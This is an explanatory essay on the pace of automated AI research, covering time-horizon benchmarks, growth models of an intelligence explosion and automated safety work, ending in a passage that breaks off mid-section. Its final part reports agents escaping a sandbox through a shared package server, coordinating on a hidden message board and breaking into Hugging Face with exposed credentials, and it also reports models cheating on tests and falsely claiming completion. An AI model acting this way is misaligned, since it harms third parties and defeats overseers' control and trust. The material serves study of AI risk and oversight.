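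Two independent analyses of METR's data suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

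Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise in time horizons between 2024 and 2025 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, which makes that early progress look less impressive. The rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours was entirely above 30 minutes, so this doesn't apply to it.

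The harder problem is how closely benchmark tasks resemble research. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks they are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. It uses horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. For the same models, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

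These times are surprisingly short, but the 80% threshold explains some of the difference. Real requests are often vague, and some are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would barely reach 80% at any length, and an imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. The disagreement is much smaller at 50%. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, so their 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

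Even a tenfold difference is important. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way of checking the answer, which most of a researcher's work lacks. Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a researcher can leave an agent alone for three working days. The trend could still be genuine, because a model could improve quickly on real work while remaining far worse at it than on benchmarks. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected, though this covers only a few months at one company.

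### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, but it let METR look at its internal records. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

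The published part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when every developer's models were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

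Outsiders cannot properly check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they mostly cannot see.

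If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who had no part in METR's assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each accounted for half of the old rate of progress. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows a range of two to three.

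Finding better methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour would have to be four to nine times as productive for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra's rough guess is that labour would have to be ten times as productive, because easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their own work has sped up by a factor of about 12.

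The match between 10 and 12 is less reassuring than it looks, because Cotra's number depends on several assumptions that could each be wrong, and the staff's number is the kind of self-report that Anthropic had warned about in June. Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting, points out in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that some of the faster progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement learning, so the researchers' own speed-up could be smaller. Still, even the lower end of Cotra's range is too large to come from faster typing alone.

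METR's findings are also relevant to what Anthropic knew in July. In the public version of its August risk report, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

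METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July, 13 days before the letter, posed a low risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's senior signatories may therefore have had considerably better evidence for the first premise than they could show anyone. That is some reason to take their belief seriously, but a much weaker one than the evidence itself would be.

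Outside observers had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Choosing and judging research

There is much less evidence on whether models can choose and judge research. TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them. According to Anthropic's alignment blog, the test contains 92 pairs, and human researchers would agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25. People also find the task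 hard. Before the raters had discussed their scores, other researchers agreed with them only 53% of the time.

In Anthropic's test of next steps, a researcher had already picked the question and the model could read the session up to the detour, whereas in TASTE a model has to judge which project is worth doing before anyone has run anything. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Nobody has shown that this explains the low scores. To find out, somebody would have to carry out the rival proposals and see which were worth doing.

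METR's November update had similar results to TASTE. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

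### Whether "close" has held up

The companies and the outside testers agree that models are very good at research tasks with a clear goal and a way to measure success, and are quickly getting better at them. They also agree that people still decide what to study. OpenAI's data on planning, Anthropic's test of next steps and METR's request for new evaluations all support this, although the three used quite different methods.

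OpenAI and METR disagree about how long agents can work alone, and OpenAI's own figures are less flattering. OpenAI reports that agents complete fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, while METR reports horizons of more than a day. TASTE, on which models did worse than researchers, also came from people at an AI company. The evidence therefore doesn't fit a simple pattern of companies exaggerating and outsiders correcting them. Anthropic's claim of acceleration most needs outside checking, but Anthropic has withheld more information about it than about its other claims.

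The companies were closer to automating AI research than the letter's cautious wording suggested, if that means carrying out well-defined tasks under supervision. OpenAI declared this goal met within six weeks. The evidence so far only partly supports the claim that they were close to automating the work of choosing and judging research. Anthropic's test showed models getting better at picking the next step in an investigation, but there is no good evidence yet that they can choose what to investigate.

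Full automation is still a forecast. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher remains March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR's assessment led Davidson to expect full automation sooner than he had before, though he remained less sure that it would lead to runaway acceleration. These forecasts make it reasonable for a company to believe that full automation "could be close", even if each turns out to be a few years early.

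The best argument for later dates is still how agents perform on real work. OpenAI's agents now need help with half of their afternoon-length tasks, so they are a long way from running a research programme. Anthropic's may be well ahead, but Naam is right that nobody outside the company can tell until it publishes comparable data.

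## Whether automated research could outrun human understanding and control

The letter's second premise is that AI progress would speed up greatly once AI did the research, and that people's ability to understand and control AI would not speed up with it. Either claim could be wrong on its own. Economists have tested the claim about speed with formal models and some rather poor data. The claim about control depends largely on whether AI can do safety research that people have good reason to trust.

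### From I. J. Good to a growth model

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Like the letter, Good also raised the problem of control. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

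*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good to dispute the word "unquestionably". Even if AI does all the research, each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In farming and semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research effort. If AI research is similar, progress could slow even after full automation.

The outcome depends on whether automated AI researchers improve faster than research problems get harder. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, concluded that they could. It covers only accelerating AI progress driven by better software on a fixed stock of chips. Such progress could be especially fast because it would not require building chip factories.

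The simplest model needs only one equation. Let S be the level of a company's AI software, so that doubling S means getting the same performance from half the computing power. Once AI does all the research, doubling S also doubles the amount of research the company can do on the same chips. S then grows at the proportional rate

c·S^(1 − β)

where c sets the initial speed and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of S multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by 2^β. Progress speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if β is above 1.

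Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With β = 0.8, the second doubling requires about 1.74 times as much research, but the company now has twice the research capacity, so the second doubling takes 12 × 1.74 / 2, or about 10.4 months. The third takes 9.1 months. With β = 1.25, each doubling requires about 2.38 times as much research as the one before, so the times rise to 14.3 and then 17.0 months.

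These small differences accumulate. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just under six years with β = 0.8 and more than 24 years with β = 1.25. Even with β = 0.8, an explosion would be less sudden than the word suggests, since the doubling time takes almost four years to halve. In that case, the formula also fits infinitely many doublings into 93 months, which would make the software infinitely good. The model must therefore break down before then, but it can't be used to predict when.

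### What the estimates of β look like

Researchers usually report the inverse of β, which they call the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. They estimate r by dividing the rate at which software in a field has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown.

Several groups have tried this. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI) covers computer chess, among other fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision and language models, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates with a new one,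 based mainly on how much less computing power models now need to reach a fixed score. The last column of the table gives the simple model's result for each central estimate.

| Source | Field | Returns r (range) | Implied β | Next doubling after one of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.20 | 13.8 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.93 | 11.5 months |
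| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.83 | 10.7 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.79 | 10.4 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.53 | 8.7 months |

The last column assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. In practice, parallel teams duplicate some of each other's work, which would make both acceleration and slowdown more gradual.

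Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the available measures of research effort and software progress are very imperfect. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper worried that its formal presentation would make people mistake crude estimates for real evidence about how fast AI will improve. That worry is fair for all of these estimates. They are good enough to show that nobody can rule out acceleration, but not that it would happen.

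### Computing power as a bottleneck

The simple model also includes no limit on experiments, but automating researchers does not give a company more chips to run them on.

Amdahl's law applies to experiments as it does to coding. Suppose 80% of the time needed to improve a model goes to thinking, coding and analysis, and the other 20% to waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the work takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if the thinking, coding and analysis took no time at all, the work would be only five times faster.

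A real company would adapt, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists allow for this with a formula that combines two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, α is the weight given to computing power, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. The 80/20 example uses α = 0.2 and ρ = −1. Whenever ρ is below zero, progress has a maximum speed, however much labour is added. With α at 0.5, the maximum is twice the current speed if ρ is −1, about 6 times if it is −0.4, and 32 times if it is −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is no maximum.

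Epoch AI took an example value of −0.4 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing and pointed out that, at that value, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The median answer was six times.

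Davidson's most interesting reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. He also responds to the objection that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which need ever more computing power. The number of such experiments the world could run fell significantly over ten years, he points out, without algorithmic progress slowing down. This is decent evidence against a tight bottleneck, though the number of researchers grew quickly in the same period and may have hidden the effect of the fall.

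Davidson also thinks the maximum speeds are implausibly low. A comment on the Alignment Forum version of the essay imagines a world with today's computing power but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. If people there applied the formula with Bob's pace as the starting point, they would conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers could improve on it by only a small factor. They would be wrong, since today's companies already make progress far faster than Bob would. The formula's maximum depends on how scarce labour is at the start, which nobody has measured for AI companies.

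Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion get well under way before computing power held it back. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, but he defines it as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better software) within a year and without new hardware. That is almost 17 doublings, and the letter's premise could come true with a much smaller gain.

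Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the compute bottleneck using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as they should have if it can easily replace researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, where anything above 1 means that one input can largely replace the other. But when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of the largest models, the estimate dropped to about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

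They don't know which version is right, and the data probably can't settle it. They had only 27 observations and assumed every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in the same year, which is very hard to reconcile with the one-third ratio. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good reason to think it did.

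### The newest estimates

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine whether better AI already speeds up research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR measured AI capabilities with an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They calculated that each extra point on this index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

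The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the gain is about 9% per point. The economists think even this is too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

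Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because they assumed that returns to research (r) were exactly 1. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the 9% gain per point would already slightly exceed it. On the other hand, the fourfold figure describes how much more people get done, and people's work is only part of research, so the true gain per point is probably well below 9%.

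Karthik Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, separates two kinds of improvement that the simple model combines. AI can become able to do more research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less computing power. An explosion requires both. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power over more of them.

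Tadepalli estimated the returns for each kind of improvement, again with 1 as the threshold, at 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli says the data are too weak to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Lowering the central estimate for efficiency by only about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

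Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the size of the training run. The rest came from innovations that improve efficiency more in larger runs. If this pattern continued, better algorithms would achieve much less once a company stopped adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and that they might have looked for other methods if the supply had been fixed. This reading would make an explosion more plausible.

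Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which probably makes an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out full automation and treats AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient. These two choices could make an explosion look too unlikely. On this evidence an explosion is a serious possibility, which is enough to support the letter's phrase "a real risk".

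### Fast progress without an explosion

People could lose track of AI even if β were above 1. Suppose automation let a company run so many AI researchers that the first doubling of its software took one month instead of 12. With β = 1.25, each doubling would take longer than the last, but the software would still improve a thousandfold in just over two years. By the economists' figures, that would add about 45 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

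The bottleneck argument also matters here, because a twelvefold speedup is impossible if the maximum is sixfold. But a company would not keep its stock of chips fixed. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips speed up both research and training. This loop is slower than the one through software, but it has already begun.

Faster progress is also easier to observe than an explosion. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 8%. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate uses a different measure, but it suggests the forecasters may have been too cautious.

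### Whether safety research would speed up too

If AI sped up safety and capabilities research by the same factor, people would have as much safety research for each new generation of models as they do now, but less time to absorb it. The letter's claim about control is therefore strongest if something slows safety work in particular.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes, in almost the same words as the letter, that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He believes that even an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. He did not think so in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Some safety research therefore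 has to wait until a model exists, and the faster new models arrive, the less time researchers have to study each one before the next replaces it.

The best evidence that AI could make up for this is an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five Claude agents tried to correct ten known faults in small models, such as deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the best methods also improved the models' behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

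Twenty-eight safety researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the faults, after spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because only they could learn from their results and their score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a company could afford many attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

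These agents worked on problems where people had already decided what to measure, an advantage that much safety research lacks. The choice of measures was crucial, because when the agents worked on only one benchmark for a fault, their improvements did not generalise. Automated monitoring also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by secretly using data from the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but nobody knows how many others the monitoring missed.

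### Research that is hard to check

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, think the rest of safety research will be much harder to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even well-meaning AI agents, with no intent to sabotage the work, could produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe.

Their argument starts with the claim that safety researchers get less direct feedback than capabilities researchers, who can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Safety researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies about the powerful model. Experts often disagree about these judgements,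 and sometimes they all make the same mistake.

Automation could make the mistakes harder to find. Companies train AI partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested for hidden aims.

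The mistakes may also be related. Suppose ten studies find that a new model has no hidden aims, and each had a 30% chance of missing such aims if they existed. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss them is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, the chance that they all miss the hidden aims is at least 5%, no matter how many more studies of the same kind the agents produce. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

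This argument is hard to test directly because errors that nobody notices do not appear in the data. Bowkis and colleagues point to errors that people do notice. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of cases. These results show that agents misrepresent their work, particularly when it is difficult, but they do not show that reviewers would miss the misrepresentation. Models' low scores on TASTE, which tests how well they judge safety proposals, are more relevant. They suggest that AI is not yet much help with the judgements that are hardest to check.

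Capabilities research also requires judgement, and models are not yet good at choosing what to investigate there either. This should slow both kinds of research, which is a reasonable objection to the idea that safety work must fall behind. But mistakes in safety research are more dangerous. A company that backs a bad idea for improving its models finds out when the next model disappoints, but it may not discover that it wrongly judged a model safe until that model has done serious harm.

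The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite the institute's argument and chose to work on faults in existing benchmarks partly because that work is safer to automate. AI can probably speed up this kind of work a great deal, but it may help little in deciding whether a new model is safe to use. If half of safety research consisted of checks that only people could do, automation could at most double its speed, compared with a 3.6-fold increase for the capabilities research in the 80/20 example. Nobody has measured the real share, and better methods of checking could reduce it. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate a claim, so that a person judges only the point on which they disagree.

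Control also depends on work outside safety research. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) argues that it will probably take years to make computer systems secure enough to contain AI reliably, and that capabilities are advancing much faster. It gives no figures for either rate, and AI that is good at finding security flaws should also help people fix them. But replacing old systems takes time even when their flaws are known. Laws and government oversight are slower still, and AI can speed up drafting a law much more easily than getting people to agree to it.

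In their online summary of the Forethought report, Eth and Davidson recommend that companies put strong technical safeguards in place before automating AI research. Companies could also assign a larger share of their agents to safety. That would help with faults like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, where a benchmark can show which methods work. It would help much less with deciding whether to trust a new model, because the agents would also produce more research for people to check.

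## What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

Most of the public evidence about the hack appeared on 26 August, four weeks after the letter. That day OpenAI released a 38-page technical report, along with a post introducing it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers published their own findings at the same time in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk, like Cotra, works at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two accounts largely agree on what the agents did but differ on why they did it.

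### The test and the models

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break into the software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions made clear that no other method would count.

Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not let anyone in. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30–40% of the tasks, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI did not check how agents had obtained their flags, and some tasks counted as solved may have been solved in a way the developers had ruled out.

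For the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards including the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its ordinary product setup, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by as much as a factor of 100. This is reassuring for OpenAI's customers, but less so for research inside AI companies, where OpenAI acknowledges that models often run without these safeguards.

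The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, so OpenAI let the agents install software from an internal server that held copies of software packages and ran on a product called Artifactory. All the agents shared this server, which did not keep their activity separate. They came to use it both to communicate with each other and to get out of the sandbox.

In July OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as a pre-release model, which suggested that it planned to release it to customers. In August the company called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The outside investigators understood that OpenAI had not built it to obey every request or to demonstrate bad behaviour.

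Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The experimental model was therefore not solely responsible for the hack, though the version of Sol that customers use has its filters switched on.

### The warnings before the attack

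The agents' message board grew out of tasks with missing files. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later another agent, which lacked a file from a protein database, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across notes like this and added their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

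By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the server. Others, in a separate research project, created a repository on Hugging Face's site using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but its agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

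OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The technical report mentions no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
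| 5 July | The agents had overloaded the server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the rebuilt server | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to defend. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the responders knew which test was responsible and that the agents were communicating through the server. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, but concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

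On 5 July OpenAI reacted much more forcefully, but it treated the problem as a compromised server. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet realize how significant the message board was. OpenAI repaired the server, reported the flaw to the manufacturer and believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

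The repairs did not change what the agents had learned. OpenAI writes that it had trained the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were both available. The company later reviewed the training records and found that the model had increasingly probed the systems around it, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. Wiping the server deleted the old messages, but the new agents may already have been inclined to look for one another.

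### From a message board to a break-in

The restrictions lasted a few hours of testing. The first runs in the outside investigators' data began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and an agent reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July. That afternoon some agents began leaving messages again. At about 23:00 an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas, which started the board most of them would use. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it.

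By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them joined the board, but almost all of those that did cooperated. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. The investigators noticed no agents that relied on the others' work without contributing, and they found only one that refused to take part because the attack was malicious.

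Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that the agents using the board "built an organization", which is partly true. One agent, which had taken over the notes of the board's founder, sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for claiming jobs, asking others to wait and vetoing plans.

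But the agents were often poorly organised. An agent that proposed a risky step gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Others overwrote each other's work or confidently predicted events that never happened. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another, after which some began to sign their messages. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it was a distraction.

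On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to hand over internal information, including credentials for its production systems. Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join the attack. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its own commands on a production server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to parts of several groups of servers.

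Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including some of the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which one. The remaining agents kept going, with much less activity, until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### The damage and the discovery

The agents ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's website. They took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, including one user's 731-megabyte file from another hacking benchmark. They put some of what they took in public repositories. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but nobody accepted the change. Hugging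 Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

Hugging Face's reconstruction is the best check on OpenAI's account. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes the company's estimate that the attackers spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. This fits OpenAI's dates well. OpenAI's agents first extracted internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the last action in Hugging Face's record was at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours later.

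The agents also used systems belonging to other people. They stored stolen material in an account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and launched part of the attack from a test environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI reports that the agents did not compromise either company's underlying platform or affect the data of OpenAI's own customers.

OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face through an alert set off by a later break-in to its own research systems, not by monitoring the agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI's agents were still taking the test. On 19 July, some of them broke into the research systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Some of these agents ran on a third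 model, a relative of the later GPT-6 Astra, and had found material that the earlier agents left behind.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail in the story. The two companies had been investigating the same agents, OpenAI as their operator and Hugging Face as their target.

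OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. The company says its new monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But someone would still have had to stop the test, and on 27 June the people who received an alert decided not to.

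### Why the agents attacked

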